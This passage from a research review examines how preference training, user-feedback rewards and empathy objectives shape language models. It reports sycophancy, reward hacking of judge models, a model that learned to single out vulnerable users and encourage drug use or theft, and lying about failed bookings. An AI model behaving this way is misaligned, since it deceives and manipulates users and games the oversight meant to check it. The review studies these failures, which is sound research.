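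They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the combined model. On harmlessness tests, activity from the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists tended to change accuracy in opposite directions. Helpfulness tests showed little sign of conflict. As a simplified example of how the conflict might arise, suppose a neuron responds when a reply declines part of a request. Helpfulness training teaches the model to lower the reply's score when the neuron is active, and harmlessness training teaches it to raise the score. A model trained on both learns a compromise and judges both kinds of reply less clearly.

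Harmlessness in this dataset often means refusing, so the experiment doesn't show that helpfulness conflicts with empathy. But it gives developers a reason to try a separate reward model for empathy, instead of mixing empathy comparisons into the data for an existing one. Tanwar and Atanasova used GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, which are very small by current standards. Larger models may be better at keeping objectives separate.

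### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

Training for approval can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees too readily. For example, a user might write, "I'm taking my leftover antibiotics so this cold is gone by Friday." One reply wishes them a quick recovery, and another explains that antibiotics don't work on colds. Raters sometimes prefer the first reply, and training can then reinforce it.

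In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

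A reward model then learns the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Under the usual formula, if raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, it scores higher than the correcting reply by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. With many pairs of replies to the same message, the result depends on the average of these logarithms, so a majority for agreement isn't always enough. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 10% of the time in a tenth, the average favours correction.

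Finally, RL amplifies the difference. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

where the gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score, and β is how strongly training pursues reward instead of keeping the model close to its starting point. Suppose the model originally agrees with the antibiotics plan in 20% of its replies and the gap is 0.41. With β at 1, the share rises to about 27%. With β at 5, it reaches about 66%. A mild preference among raters can therefore become the model's usual behaviour. If the gap is negative, the same process makes the model more likely to correct the user.

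Real reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above correction on some questions and below it on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, using versions in which the user pushes for a wrong answer. They then had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from larger samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

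This helps explain the mixed results Sharma and colleagues found earlier. Two kinds of sycophancy decreased when they used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 replies, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's RL training. The model was already sycophantic before RL began, so pre-training or SFT must have contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how strongly raters prefer agreement. Unlike most earlier work, they looked at whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement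 was appropriate, for example when the user made a correct factual claim.

An important exception occurred when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. The difference in favour of agreeable replies was then 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. People are most likely to want empathy in conversations about relationships, so a developer who trained on the Arena votes could teach a model to take the user's side when it shouldn't.

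Judge models can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values they picked because judges seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, once with criteria that emphasised each value and once with criteria that suppressed it.

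After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress it and 37.9% for models trained with neutral criteria. Emphasising a value led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

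Empathy was one of the 20. Emphasising it led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, but the model trained to suppress empathy was no less sycophantic than the one trained with neutral criteria. Making a model colder may therefore be a poor way to make it more honest. Rewriting the criteria to reward understanding the user's view, without requiring the model to endorse it, seems more promising, but the experiment didn't test this.

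Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In principle, this doesn't penalise empathy, since a reply can sympathise with someone who has a cold and still tell them not to take antibiotics. But the penalty depends on software that can distinguish sympathy from endorsement, and a model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

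### Training on users' own reactions

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake. Training on users' own feedback makes the writer and the rater the same person, and it also lets a model learn which users reward which behaviour.

In an extreme test of training on user approval, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations about temptations such as drug use or theft, the model learned to encourage users to act on them if those users would reward encouragement. When only 2% of users would do so, it learned to recognise them from the conversation and gave everyone else appropriate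 advice.

Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change, presumably because they contained few of the cues that triggered it. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. With filtering, a travel assistant that would otherwise have learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of the trip.

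Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. Their experiment shows how training on such feedback can change a model, but not how often real users give it. Most conversations were also only one or two turns long.

Later work with real users found a milder problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a "Love" (heart) reaction. They added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users.

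| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user said their day was going badly, the original model ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while the Love-trained model said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to sound as if the conversation was ending.

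In this case, training for approval made replies warmer but less curious about the user, and lowered their helpfulness scores from the reward model. This differs from the trade-off in the title question because helpfulness also fell. The effect on users is uncertain, since only about one message in a thousand received a heart. Average reaction rates would also poorly detect the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found.

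*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots in production, reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often rated the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a model of their ratings favoured long answers over questions. They also gave many ratings at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers stopped using these ratings as a direct RL reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. OpenAI had already withdrawn a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

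### Is sycophancy a lack of empathy or too much of it?

These experiments show how approval can increase agreement, but more agreement isn't the same as less empathy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting on with the user and staying faithful to the evidence. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user has expressed or implied a belief, preference or view of themselves.
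2. The reply moves towards it, by endorsing it, building on it or failing to correct it.
3. That movement makes the reply less sound, for instance because it ignores evidence, hides uncertainty or leaves out an important alternative.

Suppose someone writes, "My sister hasn't answered my message for two days. She obviously can't stand me, so I'm cutting her off." One reply says that this must hurt and that they deserve better than a sister who hates them. It meets all three conditions, because it treats a guess about the sister as a fact. A second reply is just as warm but isn't sycophantic. It says that the silence must hurt, but that they can't know after two days why she hasn't answered, and it suggests a call. A third reply says only that two days of silence proves nothing. That reply is neither sycophantic nor warm.

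The first reply has too much sympathetic wording and too little understanding and care. It misjudges the situation and may lead the user to lose a relationship. The paper's term for this is "affective over-alignment", meaning praise, validation or hedging that can mislead the user. But sycophancy doesn't require warmth, since a model that flatly accepts a wrong sum because the user insists on it also meets the three conditions.

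Researchers can't treat a rise in sycophancy after preference training as a measured loss of empathy. They would have to score sycophancy and empathy separately, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with released models.

The three conditions still rely heavily on judgment, since raters must decide when a reply has become less sound, and the paper tested them on only 48 items. They also don't cover every way of winning approval at the user's expense. Han and colleagues' Love-trained model stopped asking what was on the unhappy user's mind. Its reply wouldn't count as sycophantic, because it endorsed nothing false, but the model missed a chance to find out what was wrong.

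## Experiments that put empathy into the reward

Several teams have trained models with an explicit empathy objective, using RL, preference pairs or small add-ons to a model. Most raised empathy by their own measures. There is less evidence on whether the training made the models worse in other ways, because the teams mainly checked for losses in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

### PERM: three empathy scores and a quality penalty

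*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the Empathy Cycle, a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1981. The theory describes empathy as an exchange in which a supporter understands another person's experience and expresses that understanding, and the other person then perceives it. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward covering only one side of this exchange leads to stock phrases or to practical advice with little emotional support.

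They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It reads a message along with a short description of the user and the situation, writes an analysis of what the person feels, and then writes a reply. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives four scores:

- **Resonation:** whether the analysis identifies the person's feelings, their cause and any unspoken need.
- **Expression:** whether the reply sounds warm, natural and suited to this person. Stock phrases such as "I can understand why" earn only 2 points out of 5.
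- **Reception:** whether the reply would make the user feel supported. The judge answers as if it were the user.
- **Quality:** whether the reply is useful, clear, concise, neutral in tone and accurate. Emotional wording earns nothing here.

After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the method combines the first three using a harmonic mean:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

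Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for resonation, 0.9 for expression and 0.3 for reception. The plain average is 0.70, but the harmonic mean is 0.54 because the low score counts for more. Raising reception to 0.6 would lift the harmonic mean to 0.77, while raising expression to 1.0 would lift it only to 0.55. A model therefore gains most by raising its lowest score, and better-worded sympathy can't make up for a reply that doesn't feel empathetic to the user.

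The quality score can only lower the reward:

reward = empathy + 0.5 × (quality − 1)

If the same reply gets 0.6 for quality, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the reward from 0.54 to 0.34. Very long replies lose further points.

Wang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 3,000 messages from EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of conversations about emotional situations. GPT-4o had added the descriptions of the users. They then tested the model on EQ-Bench 3, which relies on a judge model and has the weaknesses that come with one. They compared PERM with other ways of training the same model:

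| Training | Overall (0–100) | Warmth (0–20) | Depth of insight (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| SFT on human replies | 38.2 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| RL with a general-purpose reward model | 62.3 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| RL with PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 | 13.8 |

The general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, predicts which replies people prefer overall and has no separate empathy score. Training with it still raised the model's score to 62.3, with gains on all seven qualities in the published results, which is evidence that training for general preferences need not reduce empathy. PERM raised the score by a further 4.3 points, which suggests that an explicit empathy objective can add something that general preferences miss.

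The evidence from the general-purpose reward model is modest, however. Wang and colleagues tested the untrained model eight times and its best score was 61.6, so the trained model's 62.3 is only slightly above chance variation. All the training messages were about emotional situations, and preference training on programming questions or tax advice might affect empathy differently.

PERM also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 53.8 to 63.3 and Qwen3-4B's from 83.1 to 85.7. The newer Qwen model scored far higher before any empathy training than the older Llama model did after it, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the reward.

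### What each part of PERM contributes

Wang and colleagues retrained the model with one score removed at a time. Without resonation, the overall result fell from 66.6 to 62.3, which eliminated most of PERM's gain. It fell to 65.6 without reception and 66.2 without expression, drops small enough to be due to chance.

Expression may also have mattered so little because the judge scored the wrong text. According to the formula, the judge should score expression in the reply, but the prompt printed in the paper gives the judge the analysis instead. This may be a copying error, but if the training code did the same, the model never received a proper expression score.

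Removing the quality penalty raised the warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1, but the score for pragmatic emotional intelligence, which covers how well a reply combines understanding with practical help, fell from 13.4 to 12.5. The overall score fell to 64.9. Wang and colleagues report that with a weak penalty or none, the model drifted towards fawning replies that didn't solve the user's problem. With too strong a penalty, it became cautious and learned empathy more slowly.

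Even the model trained without the penalty scored higher than the untrained model on both warmth and practical help. This result fits the earlier dementia example, in which more empathy reduced helpfulness only past a certain point. But the differences are small and come from a single benchmark.

In the user study, 68 people compared pairs of replies to written scenarios. On EQ-Bench scenarios, PERM won 68.8% of the empathy comparisons against the untrained model and 66.7% against the model trained with the general-purpose reward. On scenarios from EmpatheticDialogues, the source of the training data, it beat the untrained model 62.5% of the time but tied with the general-purpose version on empathy, at 50.0%. It beat the general-purpose version 61.1% of the time on how well the reply dealt with the situation. The study shuffled the order of the replies but didn't match their length, and people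 often prefer longer replies.

In one published example, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model calls this wonderful and asks about her plans. The PERM model's reply, which is more than twice as long, describes the moment as "a little bittersweet", suggests lighting a candle or reading, and tells her that she deserves the peace. Wang and colleagues consider this reply better because they infer that she must be exhausted. She may be, but she hasn't said so, and GPT-4o wrote the background description. Rewarding a model for finding unspoken needs can also teach it to infer needs that users don't have.

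A different risk is that the reception score could reward a chatbot for encouraging people to rely on it, which Kirk and colleagues describe as social reward hacking. To earn full marks, a reply must make the user feel "Grateful and Eager to Continue" the conversation. A good listener often has that effect, but so does a chatbot that encourages reliance. The judge is given only one reply, so its score can't reflect whether the user would be better off talking to someone else.

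### RLVER: a simulated user's mood as the reward

PERM scores one reply at a time, whereas *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team at Tencent, rewarded the outcome of a whole conversation. It used SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), in which a language model plays a user with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The simulator also keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100.

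In an invented example, the user is Dana, whose flatmate has shouted at her about an unpaid electricity bill. Her hidden intention is to hear that she isn't to blame, and her emotion score starts at 50.

1. Dana describes the argument.
2. The model works out a strategy, which Dana doesn't see, and advises her to pay future bills automatically.
3. The simulator considers what the reply was meant to do, whether it suits Dana's hidden intention, and what she would think and feel. It then chooses a change between −10 and +10. Here it chooses −6, which takes the score to 44.
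4. The simulator writes Dana's next message in a mood that suits the new score, without revealing the intention. She answers that her flatmate acted as if she had done it on purpose.
5. The model replies that an accusation like that must have hurt. The simulator adds 8 points, and the score rises to 52.

The conversation ends when it reaches a turn limit, when Dana's score reaches 100 and she says goodbye, or when her score falls so low that she leaves. If she finishes at 85, the reward is 0.85. PPO or GRPO then adjusts the model to make high-scoring conversations more likely.

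The reward doesn't depend on whose fault the unpaid bill was. If Dana's backstory showed that she had forgotten to pay it, telling her that she had done nothing wrong could still raise her score. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 involve a user who wants to hear that they aren't at fault, and another 57 involve one who wants sincere praise. But 66 others involve a user who wants help to reflect on their own part, and a further 66 involve one who wants a critical analysis of what went wrong. The model therefore learns to work out what each user wants to hear, rather than to agree with everyone. That skill is useful for empathy, but also for telling users those things when they aren't true.

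Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the main PERM experiment. They trained some versions to write out their thinking before each reply and others to reply directly. The Sentient Benchmark score is the average final emotion score across 100 new scenarios. MATH500 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

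| Model | Sentient Benchmark | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, with thinking | 79.2 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| PPO, without thinking | 61.7 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| GRPO, with thinking | 72.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |
| GRPO, without thinking | 68.3 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |

The best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations with a final score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. All four trained versions got slightly worse at mathematics and better at programming. Instruction following improved slightly in the versions without thinking and got slightly worse in those with it. The empathy reward didn't cause a large general loss of ability in this experiment.

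Thinking before responding helped with both algorithms, particularly PPO. This result and the importance of resonation in PERM suggest that a model shows more empathy when training also shapes how it works out the user's state.

### How much of RLVER's gain carries over

The benchmark and the training use the same kind of simulator, with the same language model playing the users and the same eight hidden intentions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what this simulator responds well to. Wang and colleagues tested the best version of the model with a stricter simulated user, which reveals less and responds well only when the model addresses the hidden intention. The model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. They acknowledge that the ordinary simulator sometimes responds well to general encouragement.

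In everyday chat with simulated users, the best version rose from 37.8 to 62.1, well short of Gemini's 83.3. When Wang and colleagues compared models on EQ-Bench 3 for PERM, the released RLVER model scored 61.8, against 60.1 for the untrained model. The untrained model's best result in eight attempts was about the same as RLVER's score. The comparison isn't entirely fair to RLVER, which had different training data and was built for conversations rather than the tasks in EQ-Bench. But RLVER gained 66 points on one empathy benchmark and less than two on another, so the result can depend heavily on the test.

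Training with the stricter user produced worse models even on the strict version of the benchmark, where the best result was 44.7, compared with 59.6 after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved and demanding user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

The training also changed what kind of help the model offered. Praise and deeper empathy became more common, while advice remained rare. The model went from well below zero to about +4 on a scale from −5 (solution-focused) to +5 (empathy-focused). That could mean fewer unwanted tips for people who need to vent, but also less practical help for people who need it. A judge model rated the trained versions higher for the quality of their suggestions, though. Running them on the Goal Displacement Benchmark would be a more direct test.

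### What "verifiable" means for an emotion

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually comes from comparing the model's answer with a known correct one. Anyone can repeat the check, and sounding convincing doesn't raise the reward.

In RLVER, Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because the simulator derives it through explicit steps from the user's personality, backstory, goals and conversation. A researcher can read why Dana's score rose by 8 and judge whether the explanation makes sense, which isn't possible with a reward model that gives only a number. But Dana is simulated, so there is no correct answer to compare the score with. Consistent scoring shows that the simulator follows its own rules, but a real person in the same situation might react quite differently.

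Wang and colleagues cite evidence that SAGE's scores correlate strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological measure of relationships, and with empathy ratings of individual replies. This supports using the scores to compare existing models, but training could still produce replies that the simulator overrates. Wang and colleagues checked that longer replies alone didn't explain the higher rewards, but they didn't check whether the replies deserved them.

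### Echo-N1 and reward hacking

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot, and *Echo-N1* describes several ways models exploited their rewards. They started with Qwen3-32B, used SFT on companion chats, role-play and general tasks, and then applied RL with two rewards. The chatbot could earn one point for empathy and another for sounding human.

They trained their own judge model to award the empathy point. It first infers from the conversation what the user is like and what they need at that moment. It then compares the chatbot's reply with a middling reference reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gives the point only if the chatbot's reply is better. For the judge's training data, the team asked the conversations' original annotators to check the analysis of what each user needed. The team wanted the judge to learn what suits a particular person rather than what an outside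 rater would like.

A judge can prefer the right reply for a bad reason, for instance because it is longer. Zhang and colleagues added a process-aware term to discourage this:

reward = process × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of the key reasoning steps are present and whether the format is right. As a simplified example, a correct verdict that covers half the steps earns 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever its process score.

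Performance on new examples kept improving with the process term, but without it the reward soon reached its maximum and performance then got worse. Zhang and colleagues also report that removing the term led to replies that relied on stylistic tricks and had weak logic. They don't make clear whether they trained the judge or the chatbot in this test, although the formula and the accuracy measure both suggest it was the judge.

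They also found that the most accurate judges weren't always the best to train with. The table shows how often four judges were right on test examples and what happened when the team used them as rewards.

| Judge | Accuracy | Result when used in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, WorldPM-72B | 98.0% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, Echo-N1's own 32B judge | 93.3% | Reward rose steadily |
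| Human-likeness, sees only the reply | 90.8% | Natural wording, poor logic |
| Human-likeness, sees the conversation | 89.5% | Better balance of wording and logic |

WorldPM-72B is a reward model that gives each reply a single score. Zhang and colleagues had trained it on pairs in which the better reply was usually also the longer one, so it learned to favour length. Within a few training steps, the chatbot learned to write longer replies. Their own judge was scored as correct only if it picked the better reply in both orders of presentation, so its 93.3% accuracy is a stricter measure than WorldPM's 98.0%. But WorldPM's accuracy did not indicate how badly it would work in training.

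With WorldPM, two remedies delayed the problem but neither removed it. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed it from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Giving a yes-or-no reward instead of a probability also delayed it.

Off-the-shelf models were worse judges of whether a reply sounded human. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 42 to 51% of the time on the ordinary test, where guessing would score about 50%. When the team used a judge of this kind in training, the reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became increasingly strange. Developers who want to reward empathy therefore need to read samples throughout training, even if the judge was highly accurate beforehand.

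### What Echo-N1 gained and lost

On a private empathy test, the finished Echo-N1 beat the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons. It also succeeded in 14 of 30 long conversations with simulated users, while the original model succeeded in none. The second test uses the same three dimensions as *EMPA*, the later benchmark that scores progress over a whole conversation. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped create the training data, wrote the reference replies and served as the main judge in both tests, so some of the gain may reflect the kind of reply Gemini rates highly.

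The team published results for each stage of training, which makes it possible to see where the losses occurred.

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Factual questions (ChineseSimpleQA) | 44.0 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Memory, consistency and common sense (private test) | 45.5 | 29.1 | 34.6 |

On the private test, the finished model scored 11 points below the original. The whole loss occurred during SFT, and RL recovered about a third of it, so comparing only the original and finished models could wrongly implicate the empathy reward. Zhang and colleagues blame the SFT data, in which role-play far outweighed good companion conversations. Factual knowledge barely changed during RL. These results support the view that some apparent drawbacks of empathy training come from how developers train the model, at least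 for the abilities tested here.

### Preference pairs for DPO

With DPO, what the model learns depends on which replies the developer marks as better. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) took human conversations from EmpatheticDialogues and marked the original reply as better. As the worse reply, they used a random one from a conversation with the opposite emotion on the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. If someone wrote that their dog had died, for example, the worse reply might congratulate them on good news. That reply would also be off topic, so the model could learn to prefer relevant replies without learning much about empathy.

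The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with SFT and then DPO. They tested its general language ability on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on the tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.4% on MMLU and from 27.6% to 26.6% on the other tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. They had chosen the training settings partly to protect these scores, and stronger SFT caused larger losses. The result shows that a developer can avoid a loss of general ability, but it doesn't show that such a loss is unlikely under all training settings.

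The human ratings were less encouraging. People with a background in psychology or social work rated the untrained model the most empathetic, well ahead of the trained one. The untrained model's replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 63 after DPO. When the team had the untrained model write shorter replies, the DPO model did as well or better on most questions, though not on whether the reply suited the situation.

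The original human replies got the lowest ratings of all. Training had used those replies as the ideal, which probably limited how good the model could become. In the PERM experiment, SFT on human replies from the same dataset also sharply lowered the EQ-Bench score. Both results favour the explanation that poor examples can limit empathy even when the objective targets it.

Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, used DPO to train models for people who care for someone with dementia. A language model wrote two answers to each question. The better one had to be simple, friendly and short, and couldn't prescribe medication. The worse one had to be technical, rude and twice as long, and had to recommend medication or supplements.

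Umucu and colleagues report that the trained models were more accurate as well as more empathetic and polite. The gain in accuracy may not come from empathy, because the pairs of answers used in training don't isolate it. A model could also learn from them to write less, use simpler words or avoid prescribing, and any of these might reduce errors. The instructions asked for accurate terminology in both answers, so it isn't clear how much the pairs taught the model about getting facts right.

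### Matching the empathy that people want

Most of these methods try to increase empathy, but Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, tried to match the amount a user wants. They used the *SENSE-7* conversations, in which people said beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards rated how much they felt they had received. People wanted much more when they were distressed than when they were learning a skill.

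Shayegani and colleagues grouped the conversations into four kinds of task and trained an adapter for each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. GPT-4o rewrote real and synthetic conversations to suit each task, and the team trained the adapters on these examples using SFT. They also built reward models, but used them only to test the results.

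The average gap between desired and perceived empathy fell by 72.66%, but a reward model, rather than users, estimated how empathetic the new replies would seem. Its predictions correlated at only 0.43 with users' ratings from the original study. The other tests relied on GPT-4o or on reward models trained to recognise the style the adapters had learned. The new replies plausibly come closer to the level of empathy users wanted, but confirming this would require new conversations with users.

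In long conversations, however, the adapters maintained their style better than written instructions did. In one example, someone with cancer asks about immunotherapy after several earlier questions. The model with written instructions mostly gives technical details and adds a little reassurance at the end. The model with an adapter acknowledges the person throughout, but also says that they are "doing an amazing job" by educating themselves, which some patients would welcome and others would find patronising.

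### Which studies tested honesty or sycophancy

None of the six studies reports a sycophancy test among its main results. Sotolar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested factual knowledge, and Umucu and colleagues tested the accuracy of health answers. RLVER tested mathematics, programming and instruction following, while Shayegani and colleagues measured only empathy.

Tests of knowledge can't replace tests of honesty, because a sycophantic model may know the right answer and still agree with a user who is wrong. The mathematics problems in RLVER don't involve a user who would be disappointed by the correct answer, so a model could score just as well on them while becoming much more willing to flatter people.

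PERM came closest, because its quality score includes accuracy and was meant to discourage flattery. But that score was part of the training, and PERM did not separately test the finished model's honesty, although a later rerun of the training method did.

Researchers could turn Dana's argument with her flatmate into a simple test by writing two versions that differ only in who forgot to pay the bill. A model that is both empathetic and honest would comfort Dana in both, but would say "it wasn't your fault" only when the flatmate forgot.

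## Experiments on whether training for warmth makes models less accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that models trained to be warmer made more mistakes. They tested the models where warmth seems most likely to do harm, on open questions, many from users who are upset or already believe something false. In October, Shi and colleagues argued that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on mismatched data, regardless of tone. Both studies trained control models, but their controls gave opposite results.

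### Five models trained to sound like a close friend

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sorted the conversations into refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else, and drew equal numbers from each group. That gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend while keeping all the facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had been kept.

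They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the resulting data. Warmth, measured by the SocioT score and confirmed by human raters, rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

The test questions came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), Disinfo (conspiracy theories and similar false claims) and MedQA (medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked each answer against a known correct answer and a known incorrect one.

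The warm models made more errors on all four sets. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The overall average rise was 7.43 points. Since the original models were wrong only 4 to 35% of the time, the average relative increase was about 60%.

In their plain-language summary, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" Other errors were self-contradictory. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War and then mentioned the country's significant role in it.

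The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately") and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference on average.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Most of that gap isn't due to sycophancy, because warm models also made more errors when the user expressed no belief. A preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), puts the gap at 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0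 with one, so false beliefs widened it by about 3.4 points.

### How an average of 7 points becomes "10 to 30"

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the main average is 7.43. The preprint's appendix breaks the results down by model and type of message, which explains the difference. The table shows the rise in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

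| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Roughly a third of the 90 or so combinations of model and message type in the full list show a rise of 10 points or more, and all but four of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen 32B. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases. A typical rise is nearer 7 points, and GPT-4o's is usually smaller.

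The effect of users' sadness also varied by model. It greatly increased the gap in Qwen and both Llama models, but GPT-4o and Mistral Small had a smaller gap with sad users than on plain questions. The average of 11.9 points therefore predicts the gap poorly for any particular model. All five models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

### Four checks on the cause

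Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses.

The first used general benchmarks. Warm and original models scored about the same on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and refused about the same share of harmful requests. They also scored similarly on the multiple-choice test MMLU, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points. That model made almost no extra errors on plain open questions, however. A standard benchmark can therefore miss a loss of accuracy in conversation, as the researchers argue, and it can also show a loss that doesn't appear in conversation.

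The second concerned the length of replies. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and a shorter reply has less room for the right answer. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

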